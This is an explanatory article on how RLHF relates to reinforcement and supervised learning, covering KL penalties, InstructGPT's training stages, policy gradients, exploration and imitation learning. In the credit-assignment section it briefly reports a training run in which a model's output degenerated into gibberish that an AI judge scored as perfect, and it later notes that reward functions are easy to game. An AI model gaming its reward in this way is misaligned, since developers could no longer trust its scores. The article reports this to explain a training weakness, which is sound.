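# Reinforcement learning and supervised learning as frames for understanding RLHF in language models

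## How a language model is trained, from raw text to human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of the models' own answers. It became widely known with ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. The method is named after reinforcement learning (RL), one of the main branches of machine learning. In supervised learning, another branch, developers fit a model to examples that give the right output for each input, such as photographs labelled with the animal they show. An RL system has no such examples. It acts, receives a score, and adjusts so that high-scoring actions become more likely, as when a program learns chess only from its wins and losses.

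RLHF combines supervised learning and reinforcement learning. It starts with a network that has learned to predict text and treats it as an agent that receives rewards for its answers. The rewards come from a second network, trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. How much either kind of learning helps explain the result depends on what data each stage of training uses and what quantity it increases or decreases.

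### Tokens and the probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens. To produce text, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. After "all" is added, the example model gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

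The probability of a longer stretch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of those before it. For "all the" that is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general, for a prompt x and an answer y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Products of this kind shrink quickly as the answer gets longer. Even if the model gives each token in a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The formula applies to any answer, whether the model produced it or a person wrote it. This matters because some stages of training raise the probability of text that people wrote, while another stage works on text that the model has just sampled.

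### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. For language models this is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the training text "So long and thanks for all the fish", the example model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, so its loss at that token is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If the next token had been "that", which the model gave a probability of 0.08, the loss would have been −ln 0.08, about 2.53. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

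An optimiser then works out which way to change each of the network's adjustable numbers (its parameters) to lower the loss, and moves each one a small step in that direction. This raises the probability of "all" in that context and lowers the probabilities of other tokens, since the probabilities must sum to 1.

However, text rarely has a single right continuation. If half of the texts in a collection answer a question with "yes" and half with "no", a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1 has a loss of about 0.11 on the first half and 2.30 on the second, an average of 1.20. A model that gives each answer 0.5 has the lowest possible average loss, but that is still 0.69 because the texts disagree. The first model's avoidable loss is the difference, 0.51.

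That gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the definition is:

KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over all outcomes i, of P(i) × ln [P(i) / Q(i)]

If P is the distribution in the texts (0.5 and 0.5) and Q is the model's distribution (0.9 and 0.1), the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Swapping P and Q gives 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

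The two numbers differ because each KL divergence weights outcomes by their probability under the distribution named first. "No" has a weight of 0.5 in KL(P‖Q), which averages over the texts, but only 0.1 in KL(Q‖P), which averages over the model's own answers. The gap is larger if the model always answers "yes". KL(P‖Q) is then infinite, because the model gives zero probability to an answer that appears in the texts, while KL(Q‖P) is only ln 2, about 0.69.

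Chatbot training uses KL divergence in both orders. Lowering the cross-entropy loss lowers KL(text‖model), so the loss grows without limit as the model's probability for something people write approaches zero. The RL stage of RLHF uses KL(model‖reference model) as a penalty to keep the model close to a frozen copy of its starting point. If the reference model splits its probability equally between two answers, a model that always gives the same one has a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats.

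### The four stages of InstructGPT

Most later work modelled its training pipeline on one from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3, which continues text, into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, to write and compare answers. Customers had typed most of the prompts into OpenAI's public test interface. The table gives the training data for each stage.

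| Stage | Training material | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Target or signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 300 billion tokens of text | none | none | The next token of the text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with written answers | 11,295 | 1,430 | The next token of the written answer |
| Reward model | Prompts with 4 to 9 ranked answers | 6,623 | 26,584 | Which answer the labeller preferred |
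| Reinforcement learning | Prompts alone | none | 31,144 | The reward model's score |

The InstructGPT project began with GPT-3, a model that had already been pretrained. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters. A filtered archive of web pages made up 60% of its training mix. Pretraining needs no human labels because the correct output at each point in a text is the token that comes next, so researchers call the method self-supervised.

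A model trained only to predict text at this scale learns a great deal but makes a poor assistant. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments, a reasonable guess at what might follow such a sentence on a web page. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a more recent example in which a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law.

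The second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. Labellers wrote answers to prompts, and the model learned to predict those answers token by token. The dataset had 12,725 training prompts, but they were less varied than they might seem, because the team built several examples from a single instruction by pairing it with different sample questions and answers. The answers were also short. Multiplying the average lengths in the paper by the number of answers gives about 620,000 tokens for the training and validation sets together, or roughly one token for every 480,000 tokens of pretraining.

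One detail of this stage shows prediction and preference coming apart before any RL has taken place. The SFT models began to overfit after a single pass through the data: their loss on held-out answers got worse from then on. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless continued for 16 passes, because labellers preferred the answers of the models that had trained for longer. They chose the final SFT models by the reward model's score, which they found to be a better guide to human preference than the loss. (The models that went on to RL had a lighter version of this training: two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in.)

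In the third stage, the labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Most of the answers were sampled from the SFT models. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,207 prompts yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which the team dropped. The team used these comparisons to train the reward model, a language model with 6 billion parameters whose last layer outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. The reward model learns to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number.

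This too is supervised learning, with the labeller's choice as the right output, and the labels are noisy. Two labellers from the training group agreed about 73% of the time. In a cross-check, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers held out from training 69.6% of the time. The score used in the next stage therefore predicts fairly well the judgements of a few dozen people, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. Ouyang and colleagues stress that this is a specific reference group, and they do not claim that it is the right one.

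The fourth stage is reinforcement learning, which uses 31,144 customer prompts and no human labels. The model samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring answers more probable, subject to the KL penalty. The team ran this loop for 256,000 answers, about eight for each prompt. Human judgement enters only through the reward model, which has to score answers that no labeller saw.

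The stages after pretraining used comparatively little computation. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day). SFT took 4.9 and the final RLHF model took 60, together under 2% of the computation used for pretraining. Those figures are from 2022, and the InstructGPT recipe is now mainly a historical template. Lambert describes leading recipes of 2026 as having more stages, training on far more data, and using much of their computation for RL with verifiable rewards, which are scores from a check such as a matching answer or a passed test. Several developers also train specialist models, one for each domain, and then distil them into a single final model.

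### Prediction in three stages, reward in one

The first three of the four training stages minimize a cross-entropy loss against answers in the data. Pretraining and SFT train the model to predict the next token, and reward modelling trains a model to predict a labeller's choice. Only the fourth stage, reinforcement learning, uses a score instead.

In the RL stage, the default InstructGPT models combine reinforcement learning with ordinary next-token training on pretraining text, using eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer. The team added this text because models trained on reward alone got worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Labellers liked the version without it about as much, so the added training seems to have preserved older abilities rather than produced the behaviour that people liked.

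In the fourth stage, the network keeps the same architecture and still outputs a probability for each possible next token. Each update still makes some tokens more likely in some contexts and others less likely. An account of the whole process as text prediction with some late adjustments would accurately describe most of the computation and nearly all of the data. The RL description uses the terms agent, action and reward, which come from work on game-playing programs and robots, and it encourages people to think that the finished model has goals. What does calling the last stage reinforcement learning explain?

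## What separates reinforcement learning from supervised learning

Reinforcement learning is older than language models, and its vocabulary comes from problems in which a system acts repeatedly and its environment responds. Whether the last stage of RLHF is the same kind of problem depends on which features of those problems define RL and which only usually accompany it.

### The agent and its environment

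RL researchers divide the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step, the agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a) and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine these probabilities, whatever happened earlier. The agent's policy π(a | s) is the probability that it takes each action in each state.

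For a program that learns chess, the state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and the transition rule covers the opponent's reply. The reward might be 1 for the move that wins the game and 0 for every other move. Training aims at a high return, which is the total reward over the whole game. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

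With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35. Since both the policy and the environment involve chance, the quantity to maximise is the expected return, the average over everything that might happen. The probability of one particular course of events, or trajectory, is a product:

P(τ) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

This resembles the product of token probabilities that gives an answer's probability, except that factors for the agent's choices (π) alternate with factors for the environment's responses (P). Training can change the π factors but not the P factors.

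A Markov decision process describes a problem but not how to solve it. Chess can be described this way, yet a program could learn to play by copying grandmasters' moves, without using the reward. The difference between RL and supervised learning is therefore in the feedback the program learns from.

### Instruction and evaluation

Instructive feedback gives the right action, regardless of which action the learner took. The label on a photograph of a cat is "cat" even if the classifier guessed "dog". Evaluative feedback scores the action the learner took, but doesn't show whether another action would have scored higher.

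Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, illustrate evaluative feedback with a person looking for mobile phone reception. The signal indicator shows how good the current spot is, but not where the best spot is or even which way to walk, so the person has to move around and compare. In a supervised version, someone would tell the person where reception is best in a number of example places.

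They trace the need for this search to what "best" means. Someone looking for a name in a telephone directory can stop on finding it, because the entry alone shows that it is the right one. The best spot for reception is best only in comparison with all the others, so a learner has to try some of the worse spots to identify it.

For a similar reason, the two kinds of task are not interchangeable. A designer can turn any supervised task into an RL task by hiding the right answers and giving a reward that rises as the loss falls, although Barto and Dietterich see little reason to do so, since it makes the problem harder. An RL task generally can't be turned into a supervised one. The natural loss would be the regret, the gap between the best available reward and the reward received, but computing it requires knowing the best reward. A learner that already knew how to get that reward would not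 need the loss.

A reinforcement learning problem can be partly reduced to supervised learning by fitting a model to the observed scores and then picking the action that the model rates highest. RLHF does something like this when it trains a reward model. Barto and Dietterich point out that average error is the wrong measure of fit here, because a reward model can be badly wrong about nearly every action and still be useful if it rates the best one highest. A model with a small average error can also rate a poor action highest, and an optimiser will then choose that action.

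### Four differences and some hard cases

Comparisons of supervised learning and RL usually treat four differences as one: the form of the feedback, who produces the training data, whether actions change what comes next, and whether the reward is delayed. Labelling photographs and learning chess by playing differ in all four respects, but the tasks between them in this table differ in only some.

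| Task | Feedback | Who chose the actions in the training data | Do actions affect later situations? | Is the feedback delayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs | Right label | Nobody; people supply labels | No | No |
| One-step bandit | Score | The learner | No | No |
| Classification scored right or wrong | Score | The learner | No | No |
| Behaviour cloning | Action to copy | A demonstrator | Yes | No |
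| RL from a fixed log | Score | Whoever produced the log | Yes | Often |
| Learning chess by playing | Score | The learner | Yes | Yes |

In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", a player faces several levers with unknown average payouts and pulls one at a time. No pull affects the next, and each payout is immediate. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes bandits as RL reduced to a static setting, and Barto wrote in 1995 that RL would be simple if it consisted only of separate trials, each with one action and an evaluation of that action. Textbooks still count the bandit as a special case of RL because the player has to discover the best lever from the payouts. Some reserve the phrase "full reinforcement learning problem" for tasks in which actions have later consequences. This distinction matters for RLHF because many implementations,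 as Lambert notes, treat a whole answer as a single action.

Evaluation and instruction differ in how much the feedback reveals about actions the learner did not take. Suppose a program guesses which digit an image shows and learns only whether the guess was correct. A wrong guess rules out one digit and leaves nine. If there are only two classes, however, a wrong guess reveals the right label, so the evaluation is as informative as instruction.

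A method can address a sequential problem without being RL. In behaviour cloning, a program learns to act by supervised learning on records of what a demonstrator did, for instance by predicting how human drivers turned the wheel. Driving is sequential, and a cloned driver's small errors can lead it into situations that the records do not cover. The training is still supervised, because each record contains an action to copy.

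Learning from a fixed log is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that an RL system must generate its own data. A hospital's records might list patients' conditions, the treatments that doctors chose and how the patients fared. Behaviour cloning would reproduce the doctors' habits. RL on the same records looks for treatments that led to better outcomes than the usual choice, without the learner ever treating a patient. Barto and Dietterich name the lack of a fixed data distribution as one of the two key differences from supervised learning, and a Tel Aviv University lecture slide, *Contrast with Supervised Learning*, gives it as the main contrast. In the hospital example, the doctors have already chosen which treatments to try. If none of them ever chose a certain treatment, the log contains no evidence about it, and the learner has no way to get any.

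Evaluative feedback is thus the one difference from supervised learning that every RL case in the table shares. With this kind of feedback, an action has no score until someone has tried it. In RL, the learner typically does the trying, its actions have later consequences, and the feedback is delayed. These typical features cause much of the practical difficulty. The last stage of RLHF has evaluative feedback and trains on the model's own answers, which is enough to make it RL in the ordinary sense.

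### The policy gradient

Supervised learning lowers a loss by computing its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss increases fastest, and moving the parameters the opposite way. RL maximizes expected reward, but the reward often has no formula to differentiate, so the learner can only try answers and receive their scores. A short calculation shows how to estimate the gradient of the expected reward from those answers and scores.

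Take the one-step case, in which a model with parameters θ gives a complete answer y to a prompt x and receives the reward R(y). The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) R(y), summed over all answers y.

The reward of a given answer does not depend on θ. Only the answer's probability does, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y | x).

A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to compute this sum. Sampling cannot estimate it directly either, because the terms lack the probabilities that would make the sum an average. The derivative of a logarithm supplies them. Since ∇ ln π = ∇π / π, it follows that ∇π = π ∇ ln π, and therefore

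In reinforcement learning, the gradient of the model's expected reward J on a prompt x is ∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(y) ∇ ln π(y | x), where the sum is over possible answers y, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and R(y) is that answer's reward. This equals the average of R(y) ∇ ln π(y | x) over answers sampled from the model. Supervised learning on example answers also averages ∇ ln π(y | x), but it takes the answers from a fixed dataset and does not weight them by reward.

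Belomestny and colleagues list this step, the log-derivative trick, among the central tools of the field. The algorithm that follows directly from it samples some answers, scores them, multiplies each answer's ∇ ln π by its score, and moves the parameters in the direction of the average of these products. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 as REINFORCE.

The policy gradient method never differentiates the reward, so the score can come from a reward model, a software test or a person's verdict. It also does not need a model of the environment. In a problem with many steps, taking the logarithm turns the trajectory's probability into a sum, and the terms for the environment's transitions do not contain the policy's parameters θ, so their gradient is zero. The gradient of the expected return is then the average of G × Σ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ), where the return G replaces the single reward.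 The formula requires samples from the current policy. After an update, older answers come from a slightly different distribution, so an algorithm that reuses them has to reweight them.

SFT moves the parameters in a closely related direction. Its loss on an answer y is −ln π(y | x), so lowering the loss means moving along +∇ ln π(y | x). The two updates are:

- SFT: the average of 1 × ∇ ln π(y | x) over answers from the dataset
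- Policy gradient: the average of R(y) × ∇ ln π(y | x) over answers from the model

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT and RL updates token by token. Both change log-probabilities, and much of the same code can compute them. They differ in where the answers come from and how much weight each one gets. In SFT the weight is always 1, so every answer in the dataset counts as equally right. In RL the weight can be large, small, zero or negative, and a negative weight makes the answer less likely. SFT is therefore a special case of RL, given a suitable choice of samples and rewards. In RL the model also produces the answers it trains on, so each update changes the answers it will produce next.

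### Three answers

A small example shows how much these two differences matter. Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A is bad and gets a reward of 0, while B and C are good and get 1. The model computes the probabilities from logits, which are raw scores, one for each answer. Raising one answer's logit raises its probability and lowers the others. If π(k) is the probability of answer k, the derivative of ln π(k) is 1 − π(k) with respect to k's own logit and −π(i) with respect to the logit of any other answer i.

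| | A (bad) | B (good) | C (good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SFT on a demonstration of C | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Expected policy gradient | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |

SFT on a demonstration of C lowers the logit of B, although B is a good answer, because the loss treats every alternative to C as a mistake. The demonstration contains no information about B except that it is not C. B's probability does not fall immediately, because A's logit falls twice as fast as B's, which at first frees some probability for B. With steps of 0.1 times the gradient, B's probability rises from 0.300 to 0.302 over the first two steps and then declines. If training continues on C alone, it approaches zero.

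The expected policy gradient for each logit is π(i) × (R(i) − 0.4), where 0.4 is the model's average reward. It raises the logits of both good answers and lowers that of the bad one, but it raises B's three times as much as C's, only because the model samples B three times as often. If C were the only good answer, the policy gradient would be (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09), exactly one tenth of the SFT gradient, because the model produces C one time in ten. RL can reward an answer that nobody demonstrated, but it is slow to promote an answer that the model rarely gives.

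### Baselines and advantage

These are averages, and the update from a single sample can differ. When the model samples A, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. When it samples C, the update is (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9), identical to SFT on a demonstration of C, so B's logit falls here too. The logits of both good answers rise only over many samples.

Subtracting a constant, the baseline, from every reward reduces this noise without changing the expected gradient. For samples from the model, the average of ∇ ln π is Σ π ∇ ln π = Σ ∇π, the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and the baseline adds nothing to the expected gradient.

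A natural baseline is the average reward, 0.4 in the example. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is −0.4 for A and +0.6 for B and C. Sampling A now produces an update too, −0.4 × (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) = (−0.16, +0.12, +0.04), which lowers A and raises both good answers. The expected gradient is unchanged, but the variance of a single-sample update, summed over the three logits, drops from 0.29 to 0.07. The benefit is greater when rewards have a large constant part. If the rewards were 10 and 11 instead of 0 and 1, training without a baseline would push up every answer it sampled, including A, and would need many samples to cancel the error.

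According to Lambert, the RL algorithms used for language models differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and limit the size of each update. PPO trains an extra network to predict the expected reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which is common in training on mathematics, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group average.

### Credit assignment

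In the three-answer example, the model takes one action and receives one reward. A chess game has dozens of moves and a written answer may have hundreds of tokens, and a single result at the end has to guide changes to all of them. *Reinforcement Learning*, a teaching page at the University of Wisconsin, divides this credit assignment problem into two parts. Temporal credit assignment means finding which action in the sequence deserves the credit or blame, and structural credit assignment means finding which component of the system does. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, handles the structural part in both supervised learning and RL by calculating how each parameter affects the probability of an action. The temporal part does not arise in SFT because every token has its own target.

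In its basic form, the policy gradient multiplies the ∇ ln π of every token in a response by the same advantage. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, described the effect in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, using the example of a model that makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem and reaches the right answer in three. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including those in any wrong turns the model took before it recovered.

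Karpathy regards this as noise. Much of it should cancel over enough attempts, since wrong turns normally occur more often in attempts that fail. Morris and colleagues argue more generally that features of an answer that correlate with reward accumulate across samples, while unrelated features average out. This averaging requires many samples, and the number rises with the length of the attempt.

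Scoring each step separately, which practitioners call process supervision, would reduce the problem. Karpathy says it has had limited success because partial credit is hard to automate. A program can compare a final answer with the answer key, but there is no key for a half-finished solution, so developers use another language model to judge it. He described a training run in which the scores from such a judge suddenly became perfect. The solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Nothing like that had appeared in the judge's own training, and it gave them full marks.

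### Exploration

A policy gradient can only reinforce actions the model samples. An RL system therefore has to balance exploitation, choosing the actions that have scored best so far, against exploration, trying others that may score better. Supervised learning doesn't involve this tradeoff unless the learner can choose its own examples.

Language models explore by sampling, which favours answers they already tend to give. Suppose the three-answer model could also give an answer D, with a probability of one in a million and a reward of 10. The chance that D would appear at all in 100,000 samples is about 10%, and until it appears, its reward has no effect on training. A single demonstration of D would immediately produce an upward gradient of almost 1 on its logit.

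*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) reports a small experiment in which this happened. The experiment used RL to train a transformer language model to sort words into categories. Under a strict reward, 1 for exactly the right category and 0 otherwise, the average reward stayed near zero for 100,000 episodes because successes were too rare to provide a useful gradient. Under a graded reward based on embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), the average rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The two averages are not directly comparable, because near misses can earn points only on the graded scale, so the more informative result is that the model failed to start learning under the strict reward.

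*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) uses cryptography to construct decision problems in which exploring is computationally harder than the corresponding prediction task. These problems give reward only at the last step, and the policies that an efficient algorithm tries rarely reach it, even with accurate predictors. These are worst cases. A pretrained language model starts from a much better position because it already gives reasonable answers to many prompts with appreciable probability. This is one reason developers run RL after the supervised stages.

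### Information per episode

Even when the model does succeed sometimes, a score contains little information. If a fraction p of attempts pass, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit of information per attempt on average, when half of the attempts pass. When 1% pass, the average is about 0.08 bits. A success then carries 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure carries less than 0.02. With four attempts per problem at that pass rate, all four fail 96% of the time. In GRPO, every advantage is then zero, and the reward has no effect on the parameters. A graded score from a reward model can carry more than 1 bit, although some of that will be the reward model's error.

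A demonstration usually carries much more information than a reward of 0 or 1. If a model gives each token of a 200-token demonstration a probability of one half, the demonstration contains 200 bits that the model could not have predicted. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a theoretical study of an idealised learning agent, points out that an agent learning from rewards of 0 or 1 needs at least on the order of K trials to learn a rule that takes K bits to describe. It often needs many more, because nearly all the early rewards are 0. An example of the rule usually provides much more than one bit.

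Morris and colleagues argue that the comparison favours SFT less than it seems to, because most of the bits in a demonstration concern wording and other details that do not affect whether the answer is right. SFT cannot separate the useful bits from the rest, so the model has to absorb them all. A reward contains few bits, but they all concern success. If this is right, RL should need much less network capacity than SFT.

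In one experiment, researchers froze a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and trained only a few extra numbers, which adjust the network through fixed random matrices. With 13 such numbers, 26 bytes in all, reinforcement learning (RL) raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with 13 numbers reached 83%. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% for RL and 84% for SFT.

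The gap fits the hypothesis, but the experiment has weak points. Another table in the paper, with baselines from a different team's evaluation, lists the untrained model at 88% on the same test, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how the test is run. The SFT runs used written solutions from outside the model, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might give different results. Also, 26 bytes are probably too few to hold much new mathematics, so the rewards more likely brought out an ability the network already had.

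Karpathy describes reinforcement learning as "sucking supervision through a straw" because a minute of work yields one number, which training then spreads over every token. He does not think people learn this way, since someone who solves a problem reviews which parts went well. "Reinforcement learning is terrible," he told Patel, but he considered the imitation that came before it much worse. When answers can be checked, RL needs no expert solutions to copy, and it can find solutions that no person would have thought of. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training* reports similar views from a post on X, where he called reward functions unreliable and easy to game but still rated RL fine-tuning above supervised fine-tuning.

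These are a practitioner's opinions about long attempts at problems that get one pass-or-fail score at the end. They apply less to RLHF of the InstructGPT kind, which uses graded scores. Karpathy also praised what imitation had achieved. He said the InstructGPT paper astonished him because so little fine-tuning was enough.

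## Pretraining as imitation, and what imitation leaves out

Pretraining has the form of behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to act by predicting what a demonstrator did. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, an action is a choice of next token, and the transition rule appends that token to the text. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the training data. If imitating them were enough to produce a good assistant, developers would have little need for an RL stage.

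### The web's authors as demonstrators

Behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss is mathematically the same as next-token training with the cross-entropy loss. In the formula for a trajectory's probability, every environment factor is 1 for text, since adding "all" to "So long and thanks for" can have only one result. The remaining factors are the token probabilities, and their product is the probability of the text. SFT is also a close relative of behaviour cloning, according to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*.

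The demonstrators are a weaker point in the comparison between pretraining and imitation learning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines the goal of imitation learning as doing nearly as well as the expert on a reward function that the learner never observes. This makes sense for recordings of drivers, nearly all of whom want to stay on the road. But people who write web pages explain, advertise, joke, argue and deceive, and there is no single reward function on which they are all experts.

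For any stretch of text, the data contain a distribution over what comes next, and the model learns to approximate it. Formally, this distribution is a policy, although no person follows it. After the first line of an unsigned post about vaccines, it includes continuations that a doctor would write and others that a conspiracy theorist would write, and it narrows as the text gives more evidence about the author. When GPT-3 answered the request for a frog story with three more story assignments, it was imitating a plausible author, but the result didn't help the person asking.

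SFT reduces this problem because the labellers share a task and a set of instructions, but it doesn't change the fact that people write from information that their text does not contain. A reporter who types "The final score was" has watched the match. The model has only the words, so it minimizes its loss by giving each plausible score a probability that matches its frequency in such contexts. A score sampled from those probabilities then appears in the text with as little hedging as the reporter would have used.

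### Compounding errors

A cloned policy learns from situations that its demonstrators reached, but in use its own actions determine which situations come next. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much this can worsen performance, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) built on their result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε in situations the expert visits, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, then over T steps the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the excess would be at most Tε.

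*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the loss can grow with the square of T, the number of steps, using a learner that never recovers from a mistake. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, then loses that step and every later one, T − t + 1 in total. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps, compared with 0.1 if each mistake lost only one step. Doubling T to 200 nearly quadruples the loss, to 18.8.

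More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to imitate a human expert's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart could fall off. With ordinary behaviour cloning, extra laps of data did not reduce the number of falls, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of recovering from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the data didn't show what to do right next to it.

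Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), changes which situations the expert labels:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the new examples to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off, while an earlier iterative method still produced about two falls a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger also has a better guarantee. Its excess cost grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one departure from the expert's action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. If an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T, but if a single mistake ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the cost can again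 grow with T².

In DAgger, the expert gives the right action, as in supervised learning, but the learner's own behaviour generates the situations, as it usually does in RL. A system can therefore learn from its own mistakes without any scores, if an expert is available to correct them. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard way to reduce compounding errors.

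Language models may not have the same problem. Jiang and colleagues list compounding errors among the weaknesses that SFT shares with behaviour cloning, but Foster and colleagues give reasons to expect less compounding. They analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the loss used to train language models. This loss, summed over the steps, is the negative log-probability of the whole sequence. Bringing it close to its minimum therefore brings the model's distribution over complete sequences close to the expert's, so the model is unlikely to drift regularly away from the expert's behaviour.

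Foster and colleagues prove their main result for an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. They assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses the same parameters at every step. If the total reward has a fixed range, the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the length of the task. If each step has its own reward, so that longer tasks have a larger possible total, the number grows in proportion to the length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* had shown that, without additional assumptions, no algorithm can avoid growth with the square of the length. The results are compatible because the square comes from allowing an unrelated policy at every step, whereas a transformer uses one set of parameters throughout.

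Authors do not always continue the same text in the same way. Foster and colleagues find that when an expert's choices vary and every step has its own reward, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless something like recoverability holds. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did about as well on long tasks as on short ones. A simplified experiment with text generation gave a similar but less clear result.

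### Recovering without deleting

A language model in its basic form can only add tokens, so it cannot correct a mistake the way a drifting kart can steer back from the edge. Once an answer begins "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the false statement stays in the text whatever comes next. The usual argument for interactive training is that learners see their own mistakes and practise recovering from them. Swamy and colleagues conclude that this argument does not at first sight apply to language models unless they can backtrack.

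Ross and colleagues ran a third experiment that resembles this case. Their program read handwritten words one letter at a time and used its guess at each letter to help with the next, so its actions affected only its own later input. It identified 82% of letters correctly when it read each one separately. Using the previous letter raised this to 83.6% when training always supplied the correct one, and to 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is small compared with the kart's, but the program's input included only one of its own earlier guesses, whereas a language model halfway through a long answer may be working from hundreds of its own tokens.

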